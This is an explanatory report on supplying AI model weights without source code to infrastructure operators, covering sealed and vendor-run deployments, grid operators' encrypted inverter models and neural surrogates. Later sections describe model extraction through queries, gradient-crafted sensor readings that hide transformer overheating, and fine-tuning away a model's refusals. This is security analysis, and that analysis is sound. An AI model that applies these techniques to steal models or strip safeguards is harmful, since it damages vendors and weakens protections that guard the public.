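# Sharing Trained AI Model Weights Instead of Source Code with Critical-Infrastructure Operators

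## What the operator receives and what the vendor keeps

Companies that run electricity grids, water systems, fuel networks and similar services sometimes buy an AI model from an outside vendor and run it on their own premises. A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights. The vendor produces them by running a training program on a collection of data, and the model can then work without either the program or the data. The vendor can therefore supply a working model while keeping its source code (the human-readable programs) and training data secret. Infrastructure operators are particularly interested in this arrangement because the law or their own security rules may forbid them to send operating data to a vendor's cloud.

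Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled energy company, is a current example. Its head of cloud architecture, Fabiano Sanches, explains on a page of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, that bringing AI technology into the company's own data centres lets it meet regulatory requirements. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) lists Petrobras among the organisations that want to run Claude on site. Claude's maker, Anthropic, publishes neither the model's weights nor the code and data it used to make them. As Cornelißen observed in *Claude on-premises* (2026), until December 2026 anyone who wanted to use Claude had to send prompts to somebody else's cloud, which often ruled it out for banks, public authorities and others whose data may not leave the building.

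### The parts of a model

A small hypothetical model makes the parts easier to distinguish. A vendor sells an electricity distributor a neural network that forecasts one substation's hourly load for the next day. Its 48 inputs are the load in each of the past 24 hours and the forecast temperature for each of the next 24.

The architecture is the plan of the calculation. Here the 48 inputs, written as a list x, go through two steps:

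h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

The first line produces 64 intermediate values, h, and replaces any negative one with zero. The second turns them into the 24 forecasts, y. The weights are the numbers inside W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂. W₁ has 64 × 48 = 3,072 entries and W₂ has 24 × 64 = 1,536. The lists b₁ and b₂ add 64 and 24, for a total of 4,696 weights. At four bytes each, they fill a file of about 19 kilobytes. The file for a language model with 70 billion weights holds the same kind of numbers, but at two bytes each they fill 140 gigabytes.

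Inference code is the software that loads the weights and runs the model. Free software can do this for common architectures. For the largest models, the inference code may itself be a commercial secret, since faster code serves more users on the same chips. The chip maker NVIDIA has published a reference design for running proprietary models on customers' machines, and in it the model provider keeps exclusive control of both the source code and the weights.

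The training pipeline is everything that produced the numbers. For the load forecaster it would include years of meter readings, perhaps from other utilities, and the routine that threw out faulty ones. It would also include the measure of error, L, that the vendor chose to minimise. Training begins with arbitrary weights and repeats one step many thousands of times: compute forecasts for a batch of past days, measure L, and replace each weight w with

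w − η · ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight and η is a small step size. When the error stops falling, the vendor saves the final weights. The forecaster needs nothing else from the pipeline in order to run.

### What a delivery contains

When a vendor provides weights in readable form, the operator usually gets a folder of files or a container, a package that bundles a program with the software libraries it depends on. Weight files make up most of it. Some formats store only named tables of numbers. Others, such as ONNX, also store the plan of the calculation, so the operator doesn't need a separate program to describe the architecture. Some older files made with the programming language Python can run arbitrary commands on the machine that opens them, so a cautious operator will ask for a format that can't.

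A configuration file gives the layer sizes and the number format. A language model also comes with a vocabulary file, which maps text to numbers and back.

The input scaling is easy to overlook. Engineers commonly rescale each input before training by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and the operator has to repeat exactly the same rescaling. Suppose the temperatures in the training data averaged 11 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C. A forecast of 20 °C then enters the network as (20 − 11)/8, or about 1.1. If the operator's weather feed reports the same temperature in Fahrenheit, the network receives (68 − 11)/8, or about 7.1, far outside anything in the training data. The network still returns 24 loads, but they are wrong, and no error message alerts the operator.

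The operator therefore needs the documentation to use the model. It should give the units and order of the inputs, the conditions the vendor built the model for, and the model's test results and version number. The last item is the runtime, which is the inference code in a form the operator's machines can execute. The vendor may supply it compiled, so an operator can have readable weights without seeing the runtime's source code.

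The vendor keeps the training code, the training data and the records of how its staff cleaned and labelled that data. It normally also keeps the training settings, the intermediate versions of the weights, its private test sets and the results of failed runs. The operator can run the model indefinitely but cannot recreate it, and largely has to trust the vendor's account of what data and methods were used to train it.

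### Weights and compiled software

Utilities already buy software without its source code. Vendors ship most commercial programs as machine code, which a compiler produces from source the customer never sees. Model weights also run without their source, and, as with machine code, anyone who can read the file can copy it perfectly. But weights differ from machine code in two ways that affect what an operator loses when the vendor withholds the source.

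Because a load forecaster is a differentiable formula, an operator with readable weights can calculate how much the six o'clock forecast would move if the temperature rose by a degree, or if one of the weights grew slightly. Training uses the second calculation, so the operator can continue training the model with its own meter readings and training program. If a new industrial estate has changed the district's load pattern, the operator can adjust the model without the vendor's help. To change a compiled program without its source code, an engineer has to find the relevant instruction and patch it by hand, with no gradient to guide the change. Attackers with the weights can also use gradients to compute small changes to the inputs that push the output where they want it.

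Weights also reveal less than machine code about why a program behaves as it does. A patient engineer can turn machine code back into instructions and find the comparison that trips a pump at eight bar, because a programmer wrote that rule. A neural network's behaviour comes from all its weights acting together, not from rules that someone wrote. The forecaster's 4,696 weights would fit on a few printed pages, but someone who read every one would still not know why it predicts a peak at six. Researchers have partly explained some networks, but nobody has a complete account of a large language model.

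Source code would not close that gap. The forecaster's training code contains the update step above and some routines for loading data, but nothing about a peak at six. A customer can read the source of ordinary software to learn what the program will do, but the source and data for an AI model instead let the customer check how the vendor made it and, given enough computing power, make it again. Losing those abilities matters, but it is different from being unable to read what the model will do, and an operator negotiating over source code should know which loss it is trying to avoid.

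### Three forms of delivery

A vendor can provide its model at an operator's site as readable weights, as sealed weights on the operator's machines, or inside an installation that the vendor or a partner runs.

| Form | Who can read the weights | Who can see the operating data | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable weights | The operator, and anyone who obtains a copy | The operator | The operator; the vendor only by legal action |
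| Sealed weights | The vendor, if the hardware protection holds | The operator | The operator, and whoever controls the decryption key |
| Vendor-run installation | Not the operator; otherwise whomever the vendor permits | The operator, and the company running the machines unless its design shuts its own staff out | The operator, the company running the machines, and the vendor |

Readable weights give the operator the most. It can run the model on a machine disconnected from every outside network, retrain it, and have its own experts examine it. The vendor gives up technical control on delivery. A licence may forbid copying, but a copied file is identical to the original, and the vendor may never find out. Readable weights don't have to be public, since a vendor can send them to a single customer under a confidentiality agreement.

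With sealed weights, the operator owns the computer but cannot read the model's weights. In NVIDIA's design, the model arrives encrypted, and a key service releases the key only after the hardware supplies signed evidence that nobody has tampered with it. The weights are then readable only inside the chip's protected memory. The operator decides which inputs go in, where the outputs go and what the system may log, and the vendor sees neither inputs nor outputs. According to NVIDIA, a cloud service protects the vendor's intellectual property, open weights protect the operator's data, and its own confidential computing protects both. NVIDIA sells the hardware and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, also treats protecting the data and protecting the model as two parts of one task.

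Sealing has a drawback for the operator that NVIDIA's table leaves out. An operator that cannot read the weights cannot differentiate the model either, so it can retrain the model or run the sensitivity calculations described above only if the vendor builds in those functions. Otherwise, the operator can only submit inputs and learn what it can from the outputs.

In a vendor-run installation, the operator provides little more than a room, electricity and cooling. The vendor owns or manages the machines, much as it would in its own data centre. The operator's data stays in the building, but the operator does not administer the system that processes it.

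### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had the same problem as a utility in an extreme form: its data cannot leave the laboratory, and the model's maker does not publish the model. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install models from OpenAI's o series, which work through a problem at length before answering, on its supercomputer Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) added that Microsoft would take part in the deployment and that researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia National Laboratories would share the supercomputer.

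In May 2025, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox article that Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. By 28 August, its Venado supercomputer was running o3 on a classified network, according to a laboratory announcement that month.

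The parties have published little about the terms. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and said that its researchers with security clearances would consult on safety. This suggests that OpenAI keeps some say over how the laboratories use the model, though it did not explain what happens if it objects to a use. Neither the three announcements nor the Vox article states who holds the weights now, whether laboratory staff can open the files, or whether the weights stay encrypted on the machine. They also omit the price, the arrangements for updates, and whether OpenAI may take the model back. The public record therefore does not establish whether Los Alamos received weights it could read, so the case may not be an example of a vendor handing over its weights.

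Because the network is isolated, OpenAI presumably cannot read prompts or switch the model off remotely, and would need people on site or the laboratory's cooperation to do either. The laboratory caused the only interruption on record. Vox reported that moving Venado to the secure network cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using it. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

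### Claude in AWS AI Factories

AWS AI Factories, launched in December 2025, are installations that AWS runs in a customer's data centre (AWS, 2025). The customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and manages the computers for that customer alone or for a group the customer designates. The customer gets access to AI models without a separate contract with each model's maker, so an operator's direct agreement is with AWS even when another company owns the model.

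On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic added Claude to the service, the first time Claude had run in customers' own data centres. OpenAI's models are becoming available there too, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Customers can choose among the Claude models Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, while access to the Fable models depends on the country. Installation takes three to six months once the data centre is ready.

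Amazon names three customers, the Turkish bank Akbank, the legal software company Forlex and Petrobras, and says they are "looking to bring Claude on-premises". Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, described Akbank as already using the system, which is a stronger claim than Amazon makes. No public source shows more than interest from Petrobras.

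Prompts and answers stay on machines in the customer's building. AWS also says, in its published answers to customers' questions, that only its own staff may operate the infrastructure and that they cannot log in to the host machines or read their memory. It can agree to restrict local staff by nationality or security clearance, and customers can keep the encryption keys for their data outside AWS. Amazon calls the design "Zero Operator Access" and says Anthropic has no access to customers' content either. These are the seller's own claims, and Cornelißen looked for an independent audit but found none.

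The installation runs the model locally but still depends on AWS. Customers manage it through the console and interfaces of a "parent" AWS region, one of the company's ordinary clusters of data centres. Cornelißen notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes operation with no outside connection. A utility that keeps its control systems physically separate from outside networks would first have to settle whether the installation can run that way.

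The status of the weights is less clear than that of the data. Cornelißen found no statement about who owns them, and nobody has suggested that a customer may take them away. AWS's general descriptions of its technology help only a little. AWSInsider (2024) quoted the company's goal that infrastructure operators should be unable to access AI data, including model weights, but that goal concerned data belonging to AWS's customers. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* places Bedrock, the service through which customers reach Claude, in an account that AWS owns and that model makers cannot enter. This protects customers' prompts from Anthropic but does not establish whether anyone at AWS could read Anthropic's weights.

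The price is also unpublished, and KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* found no list of countries and no statement on whether the offer is still in preview.

### What each side is trying to protect

The weights fit on a portable drive, and a competitor who obtained them would have the model without paying to train it. Yet the vendor's interest in revenue partly favours sharing them. Companies increasingly adopt open models that they can run on their own hardware, and AI Factories take Claude into large, heavily regulated data centres that a closed model could not otherwise enter, as Sizov pointed out in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (2026). He also relayed Amazon's claim that Anthropic agreed to this partly because of Amazon's newest isolation hardware, Nitro v7. Vendors also differ over how they want to charge. NVIDIA advertises less dependence on metered usage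 as a benefit to customers, but a vendor that relies on metered usage for its revenue will want something in return for giving it up.

Preventing misuse is a separate concern that matters more for some models than for others. Someone with a general language model's readable weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the vendor cannot recall the copy. The maker of a load forecaster has little reason to worry about that and will be concerned mainly about competitors.

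The operator's data also needs protection, because an attacker can use load curves, network diagrams and fault records to find a system's weak points. Keeping the data on site helps, but it may not resolve every legal question. The CLOUD Act, a US law, can give American authorities access to data under a US company's control. Cornelißen points out that the announcements from AWS and Anthropic, both American companies, leave open how far the law applies to an installation that AWS says it cannot read.

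Continuity is harder to secure. A grid has to keep running even if the vendor goes bankrupt, changes its terms or falls under an export ban. Cornelißen thinks the AWS offer keeps the customer's data from the provider much better than the cloud does, but does nothing to ensure that the customer could carry on without the provider. For customers who take that risk seriously, he sees no alternative to open models, which in practice means readable weights.

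The operator also needs records of what the model did and a basis for having trusted it, because when a bad forecast contributes to an outage, the regulator will call the operator first, whoever trained the model. A vendor's press release is a poor basis for that trust. KBY Technologies advises customers to get each of AWS's promises written into the service terms before relying on that promise in a risk assessment.

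## How power grids already use manufacturers' sealed equipment models

Grid operators have worked with sealed models for years, although most are conventional programs rather than neural networks. A company that wants to connect a wind farm, solar farm or large battery must usually supply a program that simulates how the equipment will behave. The manufacturer writes this program and often delivers it compiled or encrypted, so the grid operator can run it without seeing the control code.

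### Why a grid operator needs the models

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the grid's alternating current. Software in the inverter controls how much current it supplies and can adjust it within thousandths of a second when the grid's voltage or frequency shifts. Two inverters of the same size may therefore respond differently to the same short circuit. The grid operator has to know in advance how each will respond but cannot test this by causing short circuits on a live grid.

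The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the interconnected grid of the country's eastern and south-eastern states. Under the *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023), AEMO uses a plant's model to decide whether the plant may connect. It then uses the same model for as long as the plant operates to set limits on power flows, plan the network, check stability and investigate incidents.

The models come in two main kinds. A root-mean-square (RMS) model treats voltage and current as smooth, balanced waves and tracks only their size and timing. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model solves differential equations for the waves themselves in each of the grid's three phases. AEMO requires RMS models to reproduce changes at up to 10 hertz and EMT models at up to 10,000 hertz. An inverter follows the grid's wave using a fast control called a phase-locked loop, which RMS models leave out or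 simplify. NESO, Britain's grid operator, warns that RMS studies may therefore miss dangerous oscillations.

The South Australian blackout of 28 September 2016 showed AEMO that some wind farm models lacked an important detail. As faults on the transmission network multiplied, nine wind farms cut their output. Turbines at eight of them had a protection setting that tolerated only a fixed number of voltage dips within two minutes. According to AEMO's *Rule Change Request* (2017), none of the affected wind farms' models included that feature, so simulations with those models could not have predicted the loss. AEMO calculated that without the loss of generation, the state would have stayed connected to Victoria and avoided the blackout, though it could not rule out a later one.

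Access to source code would probably not have prevented this. The rules at the time already required large generators to give AEMO their models in unencrypted form as well, but the code of a simplified model doesn't show features that its developers left out.

### From delivery to firmware update

The most faithful EMT models contain the equipment's actual control code. AEMO recommends this type and allows the manufacturer to encrypt the code. Manufacturers seal these models because a competitor who could read one would have much of the inverter's control software.

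The manufacturer typically compiles the code into a dynamic-link library (DLL), a file of machine code that a simulation program loads while it runs. Since July 2024, AEMO has required 32-bit and 64-bit versions of any compiled code. It also wants the interface, the short program that passes values between the simulator and the sealed code, in readable form. AEMO strongly recommends, but does not require, an interface from a joint working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, and the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body. Its reasons include the interface's efficient memory management and the ability to save a simulation's state and restart from there.

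Users of a sealed model must still be able to change the plant's target voltage and power, its response delays and the thresholds at which its protection acts. AEMO may also need to vary the control gains, the numbers that determine how strongly the inverter reacts to an error. A manufacturer that wants to keep a gain secret can offer a multiplier instead. The operator can then double the gain and see whether the plant becomes unstable, without learning the gain's value. The model must also output certain internal quantities and error codes. The user guide, which contains nothing confidential, must be clear enough for an engineer with no prior knowledge of the plant.

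In 2017, AEMO reported that manufacturers were sending EMT models directly to it and the network companies, under confidentiality agreements that did not include the plant's owner. For RMS models, manufacturers often gave the source code to AEMO alone. An owner could therefore know less about the model of its own plant than the grid operator did. Later that year, the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the country's electricity rules, amended them to impose a duty of confidentiality on AEMO and the network companies.

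AEMO then asks for factory or laboratory tests when a plant offers a new function, when its model behaves unexpectedly or when it will connect to a weak part of the grid. Engineers subject a real unit with the same controls to a severe fault and compare its response with the model's. If the manufacturer supplies both RMS and EMT models, AEMO also compares the two. For a small change in a setting, the models' rise time, overshoot and settling time should differ by less than 10%.

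Once the plant is in place, on-site tests repeat the comparison. Some behaviour appears only during a real disturbance, so the owner must also keep recording the plant's response and compare the recordings with the model's predictions. Meanwhile, the model runs alongside other plants' models in simulations of the whole grid.

New firmware can make a tested model inaccurate, so each EMT model must identify the firmware version it represents. If an update alters the plant's dynamic performance or protection, the owner has to submit a revised model with evidence of its accuracy, then test it on site. AEMO or the network company runs its own acceptance tests at the owner's expense.

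### Why AEMO asks for some source code

A compiled model may stop working when the simulation program around it changes. Between 2009 and 2023, AEMO twice moved to a new version of PSS®E, the Siemens program it uses for RMS studies. A third move began in 2025, after Siemens ended support for version 34. In *PSS®E 36 Transition* (2025), AEMO told the owners of operating plants that they did not need to do anything because AEMO would convert their models. AEMO can do this when it holds the source code. Projects still negotiating a connection had to supply source code and DLLs for both versions, with evidence that the two behaved alike.

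This is AEMO's main reason for requiring the source code of RMS models. It accepts sealed EMT models, although they contain more of the manufacturer's secrets, because EMT software changes less often and older models often run in newer versions without being recompiled. If a model does not, the plant's owner must obtain an update at no cost to AEMO, at any point in the plant's life. AEMO also argued that tests against real equipment would give it enough confidence in an EMT model without the code.

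The AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (Generating System Model Guidelines) Rule 2017* (2017) adopted this approach. The AEMC dropped the words "where available" from the draft duty to supply source code because manufacturers might have read them as a way to withhold RMS code. The rule left AEMO to define when it needs the code. AEMO reissued its guidelines in September 2025. Its *Power System Model Guidelines (PSMG) and Data Sheets Consultation* (2025) described the changes as non-material, so the distinction between RMS and EMT models appears to stand.

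Manufacturers objected mainly that their intellectual property might reach competitors. Siemens Gamesa, which makes wind turbines, told the AEMC that it would not consider releasing information to a third party if that could happen. It also complained that the proposal did not specify what AEMO would study, how much detail it needed or what would count as a pass.

AEMO replied that users of a sealed model cannot see the details of its control and protection systems. The engineering firm AECOM also advised the AEMC that sealing and encryption could adequately protect sensitive data. Other companies objected to the cost. AEMO put it at tens of thousands of dollars, compared with tens of millions for some of the failures that better models could prevent. Seven manufacturers had already given AEMO detailed EMT models. When the objections came up again during work on new guidelines, AEMO's *PSMG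 Draft Determination and Report* repeated that only AEMO was entitled to source code and that other companies would receive sealed models.

Grid operators elsewhere have similar technical requirements. Britain's Grid Code requires plant owners to give NESO their EMT models. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards, and regional grid operators add their own modelling requirements. PS-Wiki's *EMT Modeling Guideline* lists those of New York's operator, which requires a model to represent every control loop in detail, include the relevant protection and match the settings at the site. The model's response must also agree with that of the plant's simpler model. AEMO's requirements are much the same, so a manufacturer that sells in both places must pass similar tests of its model's behaviour, whatever each operator decides about source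 code.

### Where the arrangement breaks down

Sealing causes the most trouble when a simulation goes wrong. If a study crashes, or a plant's output jumps between two values at alternate time steps, the cause could be the simulator's numerical method, an error in the manufacturer's code or, less likely, a real property of the equipment. AEMO advises engineers to suspect the software when they see such jumps, and to take a smooth oscillation more seriously if it lasts at least one cycle of the alternating current.

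The operator cannot trace a fault in a sealed model to the line of code that causes it. The guidelines make the plant's owner responsible for resolving the fault with the manufacturer, and AEMO can restrict the plant's operation in the meantime if the inaccuracy threatens the grid. If the manufacturer no longer offers a fix for an older plant's model, AEMO tolerates numerical faults that do not seriously obstruct its studies.

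Models that work separately can also fail when combined. Two versions of the same manufacturer's model might use the same name for a file or variable, so that one interferes with the other. AEMO asks for version numbers in the names and discourages shared variables. The equipment itself may also interact, when one inverter's correction disturbs its neighbour and the neighbour reacts. Tests of a single plant on a simplified grid can miss these problems. If the equipment comes from two manufacturers, neither can inspect the other's code, and the operator may be unable to read either.

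*Neural Controlled Differential Equations for EMT-Level Surrogate Modeling of Grid-Forming Inverters* (2026) overstates the problem in saying that current EMT methods cannot accommodate a mix of devices from different manufacturers. AEMO was already running large EMT studies daily when it drafted its earlier guidelines, but those studies depend on every manufacturer following the same programming rules.

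AEMO may pass sealed models only to registered companies and certain developers, for specified purposes. It must normally withhold the model of a planned plant until the owner has signed a connection agreement or commissioning is three months away, whichever comes first. Two developers designing neighbouring plants at the same time may therefore be unable to adjust their plants' controls to work together.

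The Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA), a government funding body, and the consultancy DIgSILENT Pacific want to change this. ARENA's *Creating an open NEM network model* (2025) proposes making generic models public, continuing to give registered companies sealed models, and giving detailed source code only to AEMO, at least until AEMO has reviewed what needs to stay confidential. DIgSILENT has a commercial interest because its parent group makes simulation software and the proposal calls for formats that work with any supplier's program.

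Even these advocates of openness accept the case for sealing detailed EMT models. They write that without sealing, manufacturers might leave the Australian market, hold back their best equipment or submit models with the sensitive parts missing. As of April 2026, the AEMC had not begun work on the request.

### A neural network in place of the control code

Engineers can share an inverter's behaviour without its control code by recording how the inverter responds to many disturbances and training a neural network to respond in the same way. They hand over only the trained network, so the file contains no control code to decrypt or decompile.

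Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US government laboratory, developed such a network for GridLAB-D, a free program that simulates local distribution grids. As GridLAB-D's *ibr blackboxmodels* explains, the network receives the voltage where the inverter meets the grid and estimates the current that the inverter feeds in. The sample code uses a window of 50 voltage readings, so the network has to learn a function f such that

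î = f(v₁, v₂, …, v₅₀)

where î is the estimated current. For a three-phase inverter, each voltage reading and each estimate consists of three numbers.

The training data come from tests on commercial hardware and include changes in the direct-current supply and disturbances of voltage and frequency. Engineers remove the start-up period, thin out the readings and rescale them. The network is convolutional, meaning its first layers slide small filters along the readings to detect patterns such as a sudden drop. Later layers combine those patterns into an estimate of the current. A converter then writes the trained network to a JSON text file that GridLAB-D can load, so anyone who receives the file can read the weights.

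The team tried the method on one vendor's equipment, then repeated the process with a second vendor's data, without publicly naming either. ORNL's *Research reveals hidden gifts of the ‘black box’ for modeling grid behavior* reports an average error below 5% over a range of operating conditions, and simulations 10 to 20 times faster than conventional ones. ORNL considers this better than industry standards require. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which supplied the vendor data, planned to test the model on a section of grid owned by Commonwealth Edison, a large US utility.

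ORNL's announcement gives an average error but not the worst-case error, which a grid operator most needs to know. Suppose a network is 3% off in 990 of 1,000 test disturbances and 100% off in the other ten. Its average error is 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 100%, or just under 4%, but those ten could be the disturbances that cause blackouts.

### What the network hides and what it reveals

The network hides the structure of the manufacturer's controller code, the exact gains and any function that the training data never triggered. Anyone with the file can still study the behaviour the network has learned by simulating many faults to see how quickly the inverter reacts, where it limits its current and, if the training data covered this, at what voltage it disconnects.

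Engineers can also get more technical information by adding a small ripple to the voltage at one frequency after another and measuring the resulting ripple in the current. The result, called an immittance scan, helps predict whether the inverter will be stable on a particular grid. ARENA points out that engineers can obtain such scans from a detailed model's inputs and outputs without seeing its contents, and can use the same data to fit a generic model. *Systematic Gray-Box Identification Methodology for Voltage Source Converters* (2026) aims to derive physically meaningful, interpretable models from manufacturers' sealed ones. AECOM's assurance about sealing therefore applies more to a model's code than to its behaviour.

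This loss may be small for a manufacturer, because sharing the network mainly saves a competitor time. ORNL's models came from hardware tests, so a competitor with a test bench can buy the same inverter and make similar measurements.

### Accuracy outside the training data

A program compiled from the inverter's code contains all the inverter's protection rules, even those nobody has tested. A neural network learns a rule only if the training data include cases where the rule takes effect and the network's input covers enough history to recognise them.

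The South Australian wind farms illustrate the second condition. Their turbines counted voltage dips over two minutes. A network using 50 readings would have to space them 2.4 seconds apart to cover that period, and it would miss most dips because they last only a fraction of a second. If the readings were close enough together to detect a dip, they would not go back far enough to include the earlier ones. So a network built like the sample code could have a low average error and still miss the feature that mattered in 2016. AEMO expects models to represent several disturbances in succession.

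According to GridLAB-D's documentation, such networks may fail in rare events such as blackouts, and their accuracy is hard to check across all conditions without a physics-based model for comparison. The manufacturer can make a better comparison by running the network and its own control code through the same simulated faults. An operator that receives only the network has to rely on measurements, which seldom include the worst faults.

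Errors can also build up during a simulation. The network's estimated current changes the simulated grid voltage, which becomes the network's next input, so a small mistake can push the simulation into conditions the training data didn't cover. *A Unified Mamba–MoE Surrogate for Closed-Loop Simulation and Measurement-Window Forecasting* (2026) treats this kind of simulation as a separate task from forecasting with fresh measurements. It proposes one network for both tasks, with specialised parts for different inputs, because a plain shared network may not adapt well to both.

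Other researchers build known physics into the model. *A Hybrid Simulation of DNN-based Gray Box Models* (2024) uses neural networks only for individual devices and ordinary equations for the wires between them. On a test grid with 14 connection points, a neural network that simulated everything violated the grid's physical constraints more and more as generators moved away from their normal output. The hybrid always obeyed Kirchhoff's current law, which requires the currents entering and leaving each connection point to balance. It also needed only 400 training samples, while the full neural network needed 2,000. However, the hybrid's currents can still be wrong if a neural network mispredicts how its device would respond.

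Kwon, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Learning of Proprietary Inverter Models for Grid Dynamic Studies*, therefore put physics inside the device model as well. They combined known equations with learned layers for the proprietary part and tested the result on a grid-forming inverter, which helps set the grid's voltage instead of following it. Their model was more accurate than networks trained on data alone. The 2026 paper on neural controlled differential equations also addresses grid-forming inverters, but only in symmetric operation, when all three phases behave alike, whereas many real faults affect only one or two phases.

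AEMO's rules require a conventional model to warn the user when grid conditions exceed the plant's limits, and not to show stable operation where the real plant would disconnect. A neural network gives no such warning by itself, just as the load forecaster gave none when it received Fahrenheit temperatures. At a minimum, the supplier therefore needs to state the range of voltages, frequencies and faults in the training data, and add a separate check that alerts the operator when a simulation goes outside that range.

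## What can be reverse engineered from weights or from answers alone

A vendor may fear losing four things: the working model, its architecture, its training method, and the engineering knowledge it learned from its training data. Anyone who can read the weights has the complete working model and most of its architecture, but learns little about the training method. Engineering knowledge leaks mainly through the model's behaviour, so a vendor can lose it even when nobody else can read the weights.

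### Reading a file of weights

Suppose a vendor sells a small network that estimates the hottest temperature inside a power transformer. An engineer opens the file and finds three tables of numbers, sized 64 × 20, 64 × 64 and 1 × 64, and three lists of biases, with 64, 64 and 1 entries. The biases are constants that the network adds after each multiplication.

A table with 20 columns can multiply only a list of 20 numbers, so the model takes 20 inputs. It turns them into 64 values, then into another 64, then into one output. The network therefore has two hidden layers, the layers between the inputs and the output. The number of parameters, biases included, is

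(64 × 20 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (1 × 64 + 1) = 5,569

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that AI software keeps weights in long, regular blocks of memory, so someone who captures the raw bytes without an organized file can still infer where each layer begins, the size of each table of weights and the values in it.

The tables do not include the activation function, the rule that the network applies to each hidden value before passing it on. The load forecaster described earlier used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so −2 becomes 0. With tanh, another common function, −2 becomes about −0.96. The same 5,569 numbers therefore describe different models, depending on the function. The missing function rarely protects the vendor for long, because the configuration file usually names it. If not, the engineer can try the few common functions on real transformer readings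 and keep the one that gives believable temperatures.

The meaning of the inputs is harder to guess. Column 7 of the first table multiplies the seventh input, but nothing in the table shows whether that input is an oil temperature in Celsius or a current in amperes. The file also omits the training data and the records of how the vendor trained the model, although researchers can sometimes recover individual training examples from the weights. If the vendor started from a public model and trained it a little further, most weights will still be close to the public ones, and a simple comparison will show which model the vendor started from.

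An engineer can recover engineering knowledge from a model's answers alone, even though no one can read it directly in the tables of weights. If the vendor's data included years of overload tests, the model may have learned how much extra load a transformer tolerates on a cold night. No single weight holds that fact, but an engineer can feed the model rising loads at several outdoor temperatures and plot the results, producing a curve that a competitor would want. The same method works on a sealed inverter model, which an engineer can study by simulating faults.

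### What a holder of readable weights can do

The simplest use of stolen weights is to run a copy of the model. Jain and colleagues point out that a competitor with the weights can also fine-tune the model or sell access to it at almost no extra cost.

Anyone who can fine-tune a model, meaning continue training it on new data, can also train away the usage restrictions the vendor built in.

A holder can compress the model too. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two shrinks a 140-gigabyte language model to 35 gigabytes, usually with some loss of accuracy. Merging is also possible. If two utilities fine-tune the same model on different districts, an engineer can average each pair of corresponding weights,

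w = ½(w_A + w_B)

and sometimes get one model that works in both. This generally requires models with the same architecture and a common ancestor.

Gradients allow a closer examination because they show how much each input changes the model's output. Suppose the estimated temperature rises by 0.8 °C when one sensor reading goes up by a unit, falls by 0.5 °C for a second sensor and rises by 0.2 °C for a third. If each sensor can be wrong by one unit in either direction, the worst combination shifts the estimate by about 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5 °C. Repeating the calculation step by step can find readings that look ordinary but make the model miss an overheating transformer. An attacker who can tamper with sensors would want to find these readings, and the operator would also want to find them, preferably before installing the model.

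Sealing the weights of a model this small only slows reverse engineering, because the operator can change one input at a time and estimate all 20 slopes from 21 answers. Readable weights make far more difference with a large language model, whose input is text and whose behaviour depends on thousands of internal values.

### Copying a small network exactly

Users can still query a model whose weights are hidden. In *SLIP*, Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) propose protecting a model's weights by splitting the model between a secure computer and an exposed one, but they acknowledge that extracting a model through its answers can succeed at any level of security because it exploits the intended use of the service.

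Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated this as a code-breaking problem, with the weights as the secret key. Their attack relies on a property of ReLU. If someone moves the inputs along a straight line, the output of a ReLU network follows a series of straight segments, with a kink wherever a hidden neuron switches on or off. A single neuron with two inputs shows what a kink gives away:

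y = 0.5 · max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1)

While the neuron is off, changing either input does not change y. Once it is on, y rises by 1.5 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 1 for each unit of x₂. These changes in slope, (1.5, −1), are the neuron's weights, (3, −2), multiplied by 0.5. One point where the neuron switches is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2. The neuron's input is zero there, and 1.5 × 1 − 1 × 2 + 0.5 = 0, so its bias on the same scale must be 0.5. Someone who sees only y can therefore recover the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor, which the next layer can absorb.

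In a real network many neurons are active at once, so the attacker must also work out on which side of each kink the neuron is active. After recovering every neuron in a layer, the attacker can calculate that layer's output for any input and repeat the procedure on the next layer.

With this method, Carlini and colleagues copied a network of 4,020 parameters using about 370,000 queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by less than a trillionth in the worst case. A network of about 100,000 parameters that recognised handwritten digits took about three million queries and under an hour to copy. The transformer model has 5,569 parameters, which is near the lower end of that range. But Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any input, and received the complete output at high numerical precision.

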